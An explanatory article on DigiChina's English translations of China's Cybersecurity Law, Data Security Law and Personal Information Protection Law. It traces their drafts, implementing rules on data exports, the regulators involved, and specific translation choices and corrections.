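# DigiChina's English translations of China's Cybersecurity Law and data laws

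## The three laws and the project that translated them

DigiChina, a collaborative project at Stanford University, publishes English translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy documents. It began in 2017 at New America, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Much of its work concerns three laws that China passed between 2016 and 2021 to govern computer networks and data: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The laws bind foreign companies as well as Chinese ones, and their authoritative texts are in Chinese, so many people who must obey them read them in translation.

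The Cybersecurity Law is the oldest of the three. China's legislature adopted it on November 7, 2016, and amended it in October 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The law took effect on June 1, 2017, and applies to building, operating, maintaining and using networks in mainland China. The 2016 text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), requires network operators to protect their systems according to a graded scheme and keep network logs for at least six months. Internet access, phone and messaging providers must refuse service to users who withhold their real identity. Operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure or data leaks could seriously harm national security or public welfare, have further duties. Article 37 requires them to store personal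 information and "important data" inside mainland China (data localization) and to carry out a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The law does not define important data.

The Data Security Law came next. The presidential order reproduced in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) promulgated it on June 10, 2021, effective September 1. The law covers data of every kind, on paper as well as electronic. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), it grades data by its economic and social importance and by the harm that altering, destroying, leaking or stealing it would cause. Regions, departments and industries draw up catalogs of important data, and stricter rules apply to "core national data". Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

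The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Personal Information Protection Law on August 20, 2021, and it took effect on November 1. Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) calls it China's first comprehensive data protection law. Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2021) uses the term "personal information handler" for the party responsible for the data, similar to the "controller" in European law. A handler needs the individual's consent or another legal ground, such as the performance of a contract. A handler sending personal information abroad must normally pass a security assessment, obtain a certification or sign a standard contract with the recipient. The law also applies to handlers outside China who sell to people inside the country or analyze their behavior.

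### Ranks of rules

All three laws rely on lower-ranking documents for much of their detail. The Data Security Law, for instance, left most exports of important data to measures that regulators had not yet written. In *China's Data Governance Framework takes shape* (2022), the New Zealand Embassy in Beijing told exporters that much of the detail remained open even after all three laws were in force.

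| Type of document | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The three laws above |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (China's cabinet) | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
| Agency rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | Ministries and agencies | Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures |
| National standard | Standards authorities, with committee TC260 for data security | GB/T 43697-2024, on classifying and grading data |

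Only the full Congress enacts "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions. Its Standing Committee, the smaller body that legislates between the Congress's sessions, enacts all other laws, including these three. According to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, a bill normally goes through three reviews over six to fourteen months. The president then promulgates it and cannot veto it. NPC Observer also notes that a few full statutes have titles such as "regulations" or "measures", so a document's rank cannot be determined from its title alone.

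Lower rules can lag far behind the law they implement. Article 66 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) gives an agency one year after a law takes effect to write the supporting rules the law calls for, unless the law sets another limit. An agency that misses the deadline must explain why to the Standing Committee. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, but for years companies had a duty on data exports without final rules on how to meet it. DigiChina's *Topic Guide* (2021) lists drafts of such rules from June 2019 and again from October 2021.

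It is harder to say whether standards are binding. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, and *New Cross-Border Data Developments Relax Some Compliance Burdens*, from the American trade association USCBC, calls the TC260 standards on important data a non-binding framework. The trade consultant Nigel Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes TC260's output as "binding and quasi-binding" and notes that sector regulators must follow the 2024 standard on data classification when they build their own catalogs. These accounts are compatible, because a company may break no law by departing from a recommended standard but is still subject to the catalog that its regulator derives from one. The Cybersecurity Law also obliges network operators to meet the mandatory requirements that some standards contain.

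### Drafts for comment

A draft for comment is a proposed text that Chinese authorities publish so that firms and the public can respond before it becomes final. Article 40 of the Legislation Law requires bills before the Standing Committee to be published for at least 30 days of comment, unless the committee's leadership decides otherwise. The State Council also publishes its draft regulations unless it decides not to.

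China released the first draft of the Cybersecurity Law in early July 2015 and set a deadline of August 5 for comments. Thirty days is a short time for a company to find a translator, work out what the draft would require of it, and write a reply. A free English version published in the first few days leaves most of the month for studying the draft and responding.

Drafts also show what the drafters considered and dropped. In DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (First Draft)* (2015), Article 25 classed the systems of any network service provider with "massive numbers of users" as critical information infrastructure. This would have covered large internet platforms because of their size. The 2016 law omits that wording and leaves the specific scope to the State Council.

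### The authorities

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the lead regulator for internet content, cybersecurity and data. It mostly appears in the translations as the "State cybersecurity and informatization department", a close rendering of the phrase in the Chinese statutes. It coordinates the other regulators under all three laws, writes rules on data exports and organizes the security assessments.

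The Cyberspace Administration is also a party body. Cory, relying on a 2022 DigiChina analysis by Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School, explains that the agency is formally under the Communist Party's Central Committee, not the State Council, and that Xi Jinping chairs the commission above it. Horsley found that the agency's power to make rules is legally imprecise in places. It has cited the three laws together as authority for some actions, and for others has noted a need for State Council authorization. The hierarchy of legal rules is therefore least certain at the level that contains much of the practical detail. The agency also helped write the privacy law, which it now takes the lead in enforcing. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* names the office of that same party commission as one of the law's two principal drafters, and that office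 and the Cyberspace Administration are one institution under two names.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the national police. It oversees real-name user registration and law enforcement access to data. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police technical support in criminal and national security investigations. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecommunications companies, and its guidelines on how industrial firms should identify important data took effect in April 2025.

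The National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260) turns policy into technical standards. It works under the Standardization Administration of China and closely with the Cyberspace Administration, and it represents China on the main international committee for cybersecurity and privacy standards. All these bodies divide their work loosely. Cory reports that foreign firms in finance, telecommunications and other data-heavy industries get overlapping and sometimes conflicting guidance.

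### Two earlier projects

English readers had free translations of this material before DigiChina existed. Rogier Creemers, a legal scholar now at Leiden University in the Netherlands, built a database called China Copyright and Media during his doctoral and postdoctoral work. It covered media, intellectual property, ideology and technology, and he translated most of it himself. DigiChina reports more than 800 citations of the database in academic papers and tens of thousands of visitors a year. The site is now an archive with no new additions. DigiChina has taken over documents about the internet from it and labels them with their origin. The label on the 2015 draft of the Cybersecurity Law also includes a warning that DigiChina has not checked the text or matched it to its own terminology.

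Jeremy Daum, of Yale Law School's China center, started China Law Translate in 2013, having noticed that colleagues kept translating the same documents without sharing the results. He described its method in China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015). The site splits each document into sentences whose English any reader can edit, and it logs every change so that an editor can undo vandalism. Only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. Daum said he did not guarantee accuracy, but readers could correct the mistakes they saw. The site's busiest pages included draft laws that nobody else was likely to translate.

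Daum and Creemers had already worked together on the July 2015 draft of the Cybersecurity Law, with Daum leading the translation and Creemers contributing chapters. Daum's site, China Law Translate, published the third-reading draft in English on November 2, 2016, five days before the law passed (Practice Source, *China Law Translate Provides Legible English Version Of "Cybersecurity Law (Draft)"*, 2016). The site stayed separate from the newer project, and The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) still introduces Daum as a contributing editor there.

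### DigiChina since 2017

In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster, DigiChina's editor in chief, says the project began as an informal collaboration among people at think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to non-specialists. They later approached New America, which became their host. DigiChina released its first publication in July 2017, a month after the Cybersecurity Law took effect.

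DigiChina received early funding from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint fund of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, which gave it $250,000 in 2018. DigiChina had by then published the first complete English translation of China's 2017 plan for AI development, and New America counted 12 contributing scholars from 10 organizations. Tim Hwang, the fund's director, complained in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum", without the documents themselves. He also described the translators as volunteers.

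On June 6, 2019, New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center. Ian Wallace, who ran New America's cybersecurity program, said the project needed a university partner to reach its potential. A Ford Foundation grant then funded two years of operation, and DigiChina still names Ford as its major funder. By the time of Webster's interview, shortly before the 2020 American election, DigiChina had more than 80 publications and more than 40 contributors.

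DigiChina has published all its new work at Stanford since March 2021, including its translations of the final texts of the two 2021 laws. In October 2021 it republished its older work there too. According to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021), only the Stanford copies receive corrections, so old links may lead to uncorrected versions.

Four names recur in the project's work on data law. Creemers is a cofounder and one of the main translators. Webster, who worked at Yale's China center from 2012 to 2017, coordinated the project from its early days and edits it. Samm Sacks helped translate the first draft of the Data Security Law and wrote with Webster about the 2019 draft rules for exporting personal information. Paul Triolo appears mainly as an analyst, including of the 2021 draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

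The credits on the Data Security Law translation show roughly how the group works. Six people translated the first draft of the law in 2020, Horsley commented in detail on their translation, and Creemers drafted a translation of the changes legislators had made by the final version. Webster then compiled the full translation, often consulting Daum's translation of the same law.

DigiChina's stated purpose is to understand Chinese technology policy "through direct engagement with primary sources". Webster's reason is that people in Washington often told him China's technology policy was all secret, when much of it was public for anyone who could read Chinese.

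The project was still publishing in 2025, but infrequently and mostly on AI. Its newsletter page lists six issues in 2023, two in 2024 and, up to November, two in 2025. The 2025 issues covered China's AI safety institute and a speech by Xi about AI. In June 2026, the newest dated item on DigiChina's front page was a December 16, 2025 study of Chinese open-weight language models. The newsletter's latest issue on data law was an October 2024 essay on the rules for cross-border transfers.

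## The Cybersecurity Law and its implementing rules in English

The English text of the Cybersecurity Law developed over three years. DigiChina's archive has the July 2015 draft, which was followed by the third-reading draft of 2016 and then by a translation of the final law, which DigiChina dates June 29, 2018. The 2018 text lists no translator.

Some of that wording was older. Sacks (2017), in *China's Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, quoted Article 37 in much the same English on the day the law came into force. Her version was ungrammatical, making the data the subject of "shall store it within mainland China". The 2018 text fixes this by putting the operators at the front of the sentence, but its heading still gives the date of passage as "November 67, 2016", apparently because someone correcting a 6 to a 7 left the old digit in.

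The vocabulary changed most in the translation of 网络 (*wǎngluò*), literally "network". The 2015 draft and the third-reading draft that Practice Source reproduced both use "Cybersecurity Law" in the title and "network security" in the articles. The 2018 text mostly uses "cybersecurity" but keeps "network" for the systems and the people who run them. It has a note in Article 76 that the Chinese word can also mean "cyber".

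The English now reads more naturally, but a reader can no longer see that the same Chinese word is used throughout the law. This affects how broad the law seems. Article 76 defines a network as any system of computers or other terminals that gathers, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information by set rules. Network operators are the owners and managers of networks, plus network service providers. A factory with an office network fits the definition, though its managers may think of cybersecurity law as meant for internet companies. The law firm Covington warned in *China Seeks Public Comments on Draft Regulation on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2017) that "network operator" could cover every entity that uses a network to operate or provide services.

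### The articles that mattered abroad

Five articles drew most of the foreign attention. The numbers here are those of the 2016 text, which the 2025 amendment changed.

Article 21 requires network operators to follow a graded protection scheme, 等级保护 (*děngjí bǎohù*). The 2015 translators used "tiered", DigiChina's 2018 text uses "multi-level protection system [MLPS]", and CSET uses "ranked". The Ministry of Public Security had run the scheme since 2006, and English-language analysts already called it MLPS, so DigiChina's choice let readers connect Article 21 with an existing obligation.

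Neither "multi-level" nor "ranked" shows which end of the scale is strict, so CSET explains in a note that a successful attack on a rank 1 system would harm only individuals and organizations, while one on a rank 5 system would threaten national security to an exceptionally severe degree. In late 2017, *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, by Triolo, Sacks and two other regular DigiChina contributors, wrongly described Level 1 as the highest. A company relying on it would have mistaken the light burden of a Level 2 system for a heavy one.

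**Article 28** covers assistance to the police and security services. The 2015 draft allowed investigators to "request" necessary support, but under the final law operators "shall provide" technical support and assistance. Article 69 sets fines of up to RMB 500,000 for serious cases and for operators that refuse to correct violations. Neither article defines technical support, so it is unclear in both languages whether the term includes decrypting messages.

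DigiChina puts "in accordance with the law" at the end of the sentence, where it could qualify several things. CSET attaches it to the investigations, so that operators must assist "activities carried out in accordance with law". This makes clear that the duty covers only lawful investigations. DigiChina also calls the same agencies "national security organs" in Article 28 and "state security organs" in Article 69, so readers could mistake them for two different bodies.

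Article 31 lists the sectors that contain critical information infrastructure. DigiChina's list includes "power" and "traffic", but the Chinese terms mean energy and transportation, which is how they appear in CSET's translation and in the 2015 draft's list. An oil company or a port operator could wrongly conclude from the 2018 text that the list left it out. CSET also errs in this article, translating half of a stock phrase about the national economy and people's livelihoods as "China's ruling stratagem". DigiChina's "national welfare" is closer.

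The article's list is not exhaustive, because the article also covers "other" infrastructure. Draft regulations of July 2017 added news media, healthcare, cloud computing and big data providers. That November, Zhao Zeliang of the Cyberspace Administration told foreign companies that he thought the scope should be narrow. In July 2018, DigiChina's *Progress, Pauses, and Power Shifts in China's Cybersecurity Law Regime* forecast an updated draft within weeks or months. The final regulations, which took effect in September 2021, leave it to each sector's regulators to identify and notify operators.

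Article 35 requires a national security review when operators of such infrastructure buy network products or services that might affect national security. The 2015 translation called this an "inspection". DigiChina changed the word to "review" in Article 35 but left "security inspections" in Article 65, which sets the penalty at one to ten times the purchase price. Article 23 also uses "security inspection", but for the routine testing of equipment before sale. Someone reading only the English could therefore think the fine in Article 65 is for skipping this routine test.

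Interim measures from May 2017 set up the reviews and listed what reviewers would examine, the last of which was "other risks that could harm national security". Sacks called the process a black box that officials could use to delay or block market access. By July 2018 the review panel had approved six cloud platforms, all operated by Chinese companies.

Article 37 governs data storage and exports. Its key term, 境内 (*jìngnèi*), literally means "inside the borders". DigiChina translates it as "mainland territory" or "mainland China", while CSET writes "within the People's Republic of China" and explains in a note that the term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. DigiChina's wording makes it clear without a footnote that a bank sending customer files from Shenzhen to its Hong Kong office is exporting data. But DigiChina's 2019 translation of draft data security measures uses "within the People's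 Republic of China" and "overseas".

The 2015 draft of the storage rule covered "citizens' personal information", but the final article omits "citizens'". Covington was still quoting the old wording in April and May 2017. Companies that relied on it could have assumed that data about their foreign customers in China was exempt.

### "Cyber superpower"

网络强国 (*wǎngluò qiángguó*) has caused more argument than any term in the 2016 law, although it does not appear there. It is Xi Jinping's slogan for what China should become in digital technology, and the 2025 amendment added it to Article 3. *Qiángguó* means "strong country". In September 2017, Triolo and Webster offered "cyber superpower" as one translation of the phrase in *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, and this became DigiChina's usual translation.

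DigiChina's *Lexicon* gives reasons for and against translating *qiángguó* as "superpower". The word conveys the scale of the ambition and fits the many uses of the phrase that imply only the United States has reached this status. But Chinese has another word for superpower, 超级大国 (*chāojí dàguó*), and officials also attach *qiángguó* to trade, steel and soccer, where "superpower" sounds odd. The entry names "cyber great power" as the best alternative, and Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues (2021) used it in *China as a "Cyber Great Power"*. China Media Project's *Strong Cyber Power* is more literal.

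Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, at first followed DigiChina in translating *qiángguó* as "superpower". He recounts in *Translating Qiangguo into English* that scholars of Chinese foreign policy then objected. Party theorists use *chāojí dàguó* ("superpower") as a term of abuse for countries that seek hegemony, and they never apply it to China. If Chinese leaders ever did, that would be a major change, and English readers used to seeing "superpower" would miss it. Murphy now translates *qiángguó* as "powerhouse" when it refers to a particular field. His objection is hard to answer, because "powerhouse" keeps most of the ambition that DigiChina wanted to convey and leaves "superpower" available to translate *chāojí dàguó*.

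### Six systems

In late 2017 Triolo and colleagues proposed a way of organizing the law and the lower rules around it. They sorted the laws, strategies, regulations and standards into six systems:

- control of online content, including real-name registration
- the multi-level protection system
- protection of critical information infrastructure
- protection of personal information and important data
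- management of network products and services, including the security reviews
- management of cybersecurity incidents

Each document had its own bureaucratic backers and means of enforcement. Triolo and colleagues argued that the documents formed an interconnected matrix, not a tidy hierarchy. For example, the security reviews applied to purchases for critical information infrastructure, so their scope was unclear until the State Council defined that term. The reviews also overlapped with the police ministry's protection scheme, and the agencies responsible for the two had not settled who would check what. Sacks had counted at least four separate security audits that a foreign company might face.

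This reading helped explain the delays, because a company waiting for a missing regulation was often waiting for two agencies to settle a dispute about something else. By July 2018, DigiChina saw the Cyberspace Administration gaining the advantage, because the police ministry's own draft for a new protection scheme put the Cyberspace Administration's parent commission in charge.

The grouping of personal information with important data was less durable. In 2019 the regulator began writing separate export rules for each, and in 2021 the legislature passed a separate law for each.

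### Rules on personal and important data

The Personal Information Security Specification, a TC260 standard, took effect in May 2018 and gave detailed rules on consent, collection and sharing. It was officially non-binding, but DigiChina reported that authorities had cited it against large companies, including Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial. DigiChina published its English version in February 2019, days after the drafters released a revision.

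The standard supplied its own English for some terms, such as "personal data controller", but the translators wrote "personal information controller", following the plain meaning of the Chinese. This matches the vocabulary of the Cybersecurity Law, though a European lawyer would have found the official term more familiar. The translators left out the appendices, two of which set out the categories of personal and sensitive information, so a company could not classify its data from the translation alone. Under the standard, companies exporting data were to follow the government's assessment measures, which were not yet final.

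DigiChina worked much faster on the draft Data Security Management Measures. The Cyberspace Administration released the draft on May 28, 2019, and DigiChina published a full translation on May 31, four weeks before comments closed. The draft covered far more than data storage and exports. It would require anyone collecting data automatically from a website to stop on request if the collection exceeded a third of the site's traffic, and it would require operators to label news articles and posts written by AI.

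It also supplied the missing definition of important data. The term would mean data whose disclosure could directly affect national security, economic security, social stability or public health, such as unpublished government information or large-scale genetic data. Personal information and companies' ordinary production and management records would generally fall outside it. Exporting important data would require a risk assessment and a regulator's approval.

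### The dispute over data exports

On April 11, 2017, seven weeks before the law took effect, the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on data exports. They were supposed to implement Article 37, which bound only operators of critical information infrastructure, but the draft covered all "network operators". They would have to store personal information and important data in China and assess their own exports in advance. Regulators would assess the larger or more sensitive transfers. Covington pointed out that the law itself had no matching penalty for ordinary network operators.

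After protests from Chinese and foreign companies, the agency showed a revised draft to foreign stakeholders on May 19. Covington's *China Releases Near-final Draft of Regulation on Cross-border Data Transfers* (2017) prints it with the changes marked. The new draft dropped the duty to store data in China, counted sending an email abroad or shopping on a foreign website as consent, and delayed enforcement until the end of 2018. But every network operator still had to assess its data exports. The draft also removed the 60-working-day limit on regulators' reviews, so a company could no longer tell how long a review might take.

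A revised draft of the companion guidelines followed on August 31. According to Covington's *China Seeks Comments on Updated Draft of Cross-Border Data Transfer Security Assessment* (2017), this draft too covered all network operators, and it counted non-public data stored in China as exported even if someone abroad only opened it.

The United States raised the matter at the World Trade Organization in late September. In a two-page filing quoted in VOA's *WTO Filing*, it argued that the measures would "disrupt, deter, and in many cases, prohibit" routine transfers of information, and that foreign suppliers would suffer most because they must regularly send data back to headquarters. It asked China not to issue or implement final measures until it had addressed these concerns. *WTO Filing* also states that the law requires companies to store all data in China, but Article 37 does not require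 this.

DigiChina replied in October with New America's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China's Cybersecurity Law* (2017). It argued that the American filing assumed the worst about ambiguous drafts and overlooked a real debate inside China. Alibaba's researchers had argued for free data flows, since the company had handled more than 21 million cross-border export orders in 2015. Hong Yanqing, deputy head of the group drafting the guidelines, had written that data flows were the norm and restrictions the exception. A research institute under the police ministry had responded to the filing on WeChat, conceding that "the controversy and compromise has not yet been resolved". DigiChina concluded that the final rules might be less bleak than critics feared.

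The evidence of a debate was good, though a short WeChat post is weak evidence of what a ministry thinks. DigiChina's account of the drafts was weaker. It dated the rule on implied consent, and the removal of a 1,000-gigabyte threshold for official assessment, to an unpublished August draft, but Covington's marked-up text shows both changes in May. DigiChina also took the removal of the general localization requirement as a sign that the filing was too pessimistic, but the filing objected to the rules on transfers, and the revised measures still applied to every network operator.

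DigiChina had also predicted that requests to scrap or halt the measures would probably fail. Sacks had been blunter in June, writing that industry groups seeking a delay were "wasting their energy". But in July 2018 DigiChina reported that the authorities had suspended work on the measures within weeks of its prediction, before President Trump's visit to China in November 2017. The authorities postponed the guidelines in April 2018. DigiChina attributed the suspension to pressure from a coalition led by the United States and Japan, but cited no Chinese statement of the reason. It also saw signs that the rules might return in a stricter form.

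On June 13, 2019, the Cyberspace Administration issued a new draft covering only personal information, and DigiChina published a translation the same day. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, noted that the draft again extended the duty to ordinary network operators and now required a government assessment before any export. WilmerHale's *Security Assessments for Cross-Border Personal Information Transfers* also found it more demanding than the 2017 draft. In DigiChina (2019), Webster and Sacks asked whether it replaced the earlier drafts or would overlap with them, which the text did not make clear.

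That draft never took effect either. Dentons' *China Releases New Draft Measures of Security Assessment for Data Cross-Border Transfer* calls the next draft, from October 2021, the regulator's third try. That draft led to final measures that took effect on September 1, 2022, more than five years after the law did. The regulator relaxed them in March 2024.

| Text | Main cases in which exporting personal information required a government assessment |
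|---|---|
| April 2017 draft | Data on more than 500,000 people, more than 1,000 gigabytes, or any export by an operator of critical information infrastructure |
| May 2017 draft | Data on more than 500,000 people |
| June 2019 draft | Every export by a network operator |
| September 2022 measures | Any export by an operator of critical information infrastructure or by a company handling data on more than 1 million people; for others, exports covering 100,000 people (10,000 for sensitive data) since the start of the previous year |
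| March 2024 provisions | Exports by operators of critical information infrastructure; for others, more than 1 million people (10,000 for sensitive data) since the start of the current year, with exemptions |

An ordinary company that sends non-sensitive data on 300,000 customers abroad each year would have needed no government assessment under the May 2017 draft. It would have needed one under the 2019 draft and did need one under the 2022 measures. Since March 2024 it has needed only a standard contract or a certification. Important data still requires an assessment, but companies no longer have to treat data as important unless a regulator has told them or publicly announced that it is.

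The American reading was therefore more accurate until 2024, and DigiChina's has been more accurate since. A requirement for every network operator to store data in China, the worst case in 2017, never became law. But the easing DigiChina expected took more than six years, and stricter rules were in force for 18 months before it came. The 2024 exemptions cover many transfers needed to manage employees or fulfil a customer's cross-border order, which are among the routine flows the American filing had said the rules would disrupt.

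## The drafts of the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law

While the rules on data exports went through repeated drafts, China's legislature was writing two broader data laws. It put a draft Data Security Law on its website at the beginning of July 2020, then took it down. DigiChina translated a copy that NPC Observer had republished and warned that details might still change. By July 3 the draft was back online, and the deadline for comments had moved from July 31 to August 16.

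DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* (July 9, 2020) identified five developments in the draft. The law passed in June 2021 kept all five but changed the details of each.

| Subject | July 2020 draft | June 2021 law |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying data | Regions and departments draw up catalogs of important data (Article 19) | A national body coordinates the catalogs, and "core national data" gets stricter treatment (Article 21) |
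| State access to company data | Police and security agencies need strict approval, and companies must cooperate (Article 32) | Same duty, plus fines for refusing (Articles 35 and 48) |
| Data trading | The state cultivates a market, and fines brokers whose failure to check sources lets illegal data change hands (Articles 17, 30 and 43) | Same market, with fines for any failure to check (Articles 19, 33 and 47) |
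| Regulators | Ministries, police and the Cyberspace Administration divide the work (Article 7) | Similar division, under a new coordination mechanism (Articles 5 and 6) |
| Relations with other countries | Liability for acts abroad, export controls, countermeasures, and approval before giving data to foreign law enforcement (Articles 2, 23, 24 and 33) | All kept, with fines of up to 5 million yuan for giving data to foreign courts or police without approval (Articles 2, 25, 26, 36 and 48) |

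The classification system reversed earlier practice, in which companies graded their own data. In an essay summarized by DigiChina, Hong Yanqing, who had worked on the 2017 export guidelines, argued that companies could overlook harm to individuals and society, and that regulators faced a different scheme at every firm. For example, a state-owned company might put its staff records in one category even though the rules on personal information, trade secrets and important data could all apply to them. The final law moved further from self-grading. *China Issues Data Security Law* (2021), by the American law firm Hunton, lists the system for core data and the coordination mechanism among the differences from earlier drafts.

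DigiChina's most hopeful suggestion was that the approval requirement for state access could be a step toward limiting the National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work without setting limits. DigiChina also asked which procedures would apply, how a company could contest a demand, and whether written rules would restrain the security agencies at all. The final law leaves all these questions open. It still refers to "strict approval procedures" in unnamed state provisions, and it adds a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for companies that refuse to cooperate. The changes therefore strengthened the state's position and gave companies no new protection.

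DigiChina correctly expected overlap among the regulators. It noticed that the draft created a new data security review without naming an agency to run it, and Article 24 of the final law does not name one either. DigiChina was less accurate in spring 2021, when it forecast in *China’s Draft Privacy Law Adds Platform Self-Governance, Solidifies CAC’s Role* that the Ministry of Public Security would lead on data security and the Cyberspace Administration on personal information. The final law builds on the ministry's multi-level protection system but gives overall coordination to a mechanism under the party's national security leadership.

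### Four English texts of the privacy law

The Personal Information Protection Law has a longer history in English. DigiChina's earliest text is *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, a proposal by two scholars (Zhang and Ge, 2019). It has 106 articles, with separate chapters for "information businesses" and government departments. It also proposed a do-not-call register for marketing, an idea taken partly from Singapore. The official drafts have no such register and put companies and state bodies under one set of rules, with a short section of exceptions for the state. DigiChina (2021) notes that the proposal was never an official draft. The English translation came unedited from Creemers's old blog, and the later translations do not build on it.

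Creemers, Mingli Shi and Lauren Dudley translated the October 2020 draft of the Personal Information Protection Law, and Webster edited their work. DigiChina revised that translation for the April 2021 draft, and Creemers and Webster revised the April translation for the final law. Each translation came out on the day China published the Chinese text.

This method saves time and makes the versions easy to compare, since most unchanged clauses keep the same English. But some of the English changed when the Chinese did not. The right to "access" one's information in the October 2020 draft became a right to "consult" it in the final text, though the Chinese word in both is 查阅 (*cháyuè*). Likewise, the draft says handlers may not "publish" personal information and the final text says they may not "disclose" it, but both use 公开 (*gōngkāi*). "Publish" was the better translation because 公开 means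 making information public. A company can disclose a file to a single business partner, but a different article covers giving data to partners.

### What legislators changed

Article 13 lists the grounds on which a handler may use personal information. The October draft had six: consent, a contract with the person, legal duties, emergencies, news reporting in the public interest, and other cases that laws or regulations provide for. The April draft added a seventh, for information that is already public, as Hunton's *China Issues Second Version of the Draft Personal Information Protection Law* (2021) noted.

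The final text puts the change that mattered most to employers, the addition of staff management, under the contract ground, so it does not show in the count. Legislators reported the addition on August 17, 2021, three days before the law passed. According to the committee reports in the NPC Standing Committee Gazette's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), companies and experts had pointed out that employers need personal information to manage staff. Some members of the Standing Committee wanted a limit, so by August 19 the text covered only staff management under lawful workplace rules and lawfully signed collective contracts.

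Other business requests failed. The US-China Business Council's *美中贸易全国委员会关于《中华人民共和国个人信息保护法（草案）》的反馈意见*, a submission for more than 220 companies, objected that Article 3 applied the law to foreign firms in any "other circumstances" that laws or regulations might name. It argued that companies could not estimate their burden under such a clause, but the final law keeps it.

The rules on automated decisions moved from Article 25 to Article 24 and gained a limit on unfair pricing. Chinese consumers had complained about 大数据杀熟 (*dà shùjù shā shú*), the use of big data to overcharge regular customers. Xinhua's *Draft law proposes banning big data-enabled price discrimination* (2021) reported the new rule when the draft went to its third reading. DigiChina (2021) called it an explicit ban on price discrimination. That description is slightly too broad, because the article forbids only "unreasonable"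 differences in price and other terms, so a student discount would probably still be allowed. DigiChina also noted that the rule would be hard to enforce, because the accusations against ride-hailing and travel platforms came from customers' experience and nobody had identified code written to overcharge people.

Two smaller changes to the same article favored companies. The October draft allowed anyone who believed that an automated decision had a major effect on them to demand an explanation, while the final text requires the decision to have such an effect. The draft also required companies that use algorithms for marketing to offer an option that ignored the customer's characteristics, but the final law allows them to offer a convenient way to refuse instead.

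Article 41 became stricter. The October draft required approval for sending personal information abroad as part of international judicial or law enforcement assistance, so a company could argue that it needed no approval to answer a foreign court directly. The April draft ruled out that argument, and the final law forbids handlers to give information stored in China to any foreign judicial or law enforcement agency without approval, much as the Data Security Law does.

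DigiChina traced these provisions to Chinese concern about the American CLOUD Act, under which the United States can demand data that its companies hold in other countries. A company subject to both legal systems might have to break one law to obey the other. DigiChina also reported the Chinese argument, made by Wu Shenkuo of Beijing Normal University, that other countries have similar restrictions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also blocks some transfers to foreign courts.

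Article 45 of the Personal Information Protection Law originally let people see and copy their information. The August text added the right to have it moved to another handler. The NPC Standing Committee Gazette says legislators borrowed this right from foreign law. It depends on conditions that the Cyberspace Administration sets, so users can't tell from the article alone when a company must comply. DigiChina expected the right to weaken large platforms' hold over their users, but it warned about incompatible formats, costs for small firms, and chat histories or photos that contain other people's data.

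DigiChina also tracked how far the Personal Information Protection Law would bind the state. The October draft required state bodies to notify people and obtain their consent, with exceptions, but the final law requires only notice. The April draft had already dropped, without explanation, a rule against state bodies publishing personal information or passing it on. DigiChina noted that the general ban on publication still covers state bodies in principle, and that people can now sue when a handler rejects a request about their information. It thought a separate law on government handling of personal information might do more to bind the state than either provision.

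### The published corrections

DigiChina's translations carry dated notes of their main corrections, several of which affect what a company must do. On January 5, 2021, DigiChina changed its translation of 单独同意 (*dāndú tóngyì*) from "specific consent" to "separate consent" throughout the October draft. A handler needs this kind of consent to pass personal information to another handler, publish it, send it abroad or use sensitive information. The GDPR requires all consent to be specific, so a reader who knows European law could have mistaken "specific consent" for the ordinary standard. "Separate" makes clear that the company must ask for consent to the particular act on its own. A hotel group that relies on consent to send guest records abroad could not get it through a single click accepting its whole privacy policy. The law does not define the term, and other translations differ. Article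 39 in the version on CYRILLA, an online collection of laws, still has "specific consent".

Article 43 lets China respond to countries that discriminate against it over personal information. DigiChina called this response "retaliatory measures" in its October and April translations and, for two days, in its translation of the final law. On August 22, 2021, after comments from Horsley, it changed "retaliatory" to "reciprocal".

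The October draft of the Personal Information Protection Law, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法(草案)*, has 采取相应措施 (*cǎiqǔ xiāngyìng cuòshī*), "take corresponding measures". The final law has 对等采取措施 (*duìděng cǎiqǔ cuòshī*), "take measures on a reciprocal basis", which replaces a vague term with one that implies a response equivalent to the other country's act. The translators also corrected their English, which had referred to retaliation and had been too strong from the beginning. Someone comparing the October English with the corrected final text could therefore wrongly conclude that the legislature had replaced retaliation with reciprocity, while someone who read only the correction note could wrongly conclude that the Chinese had stayed the same.

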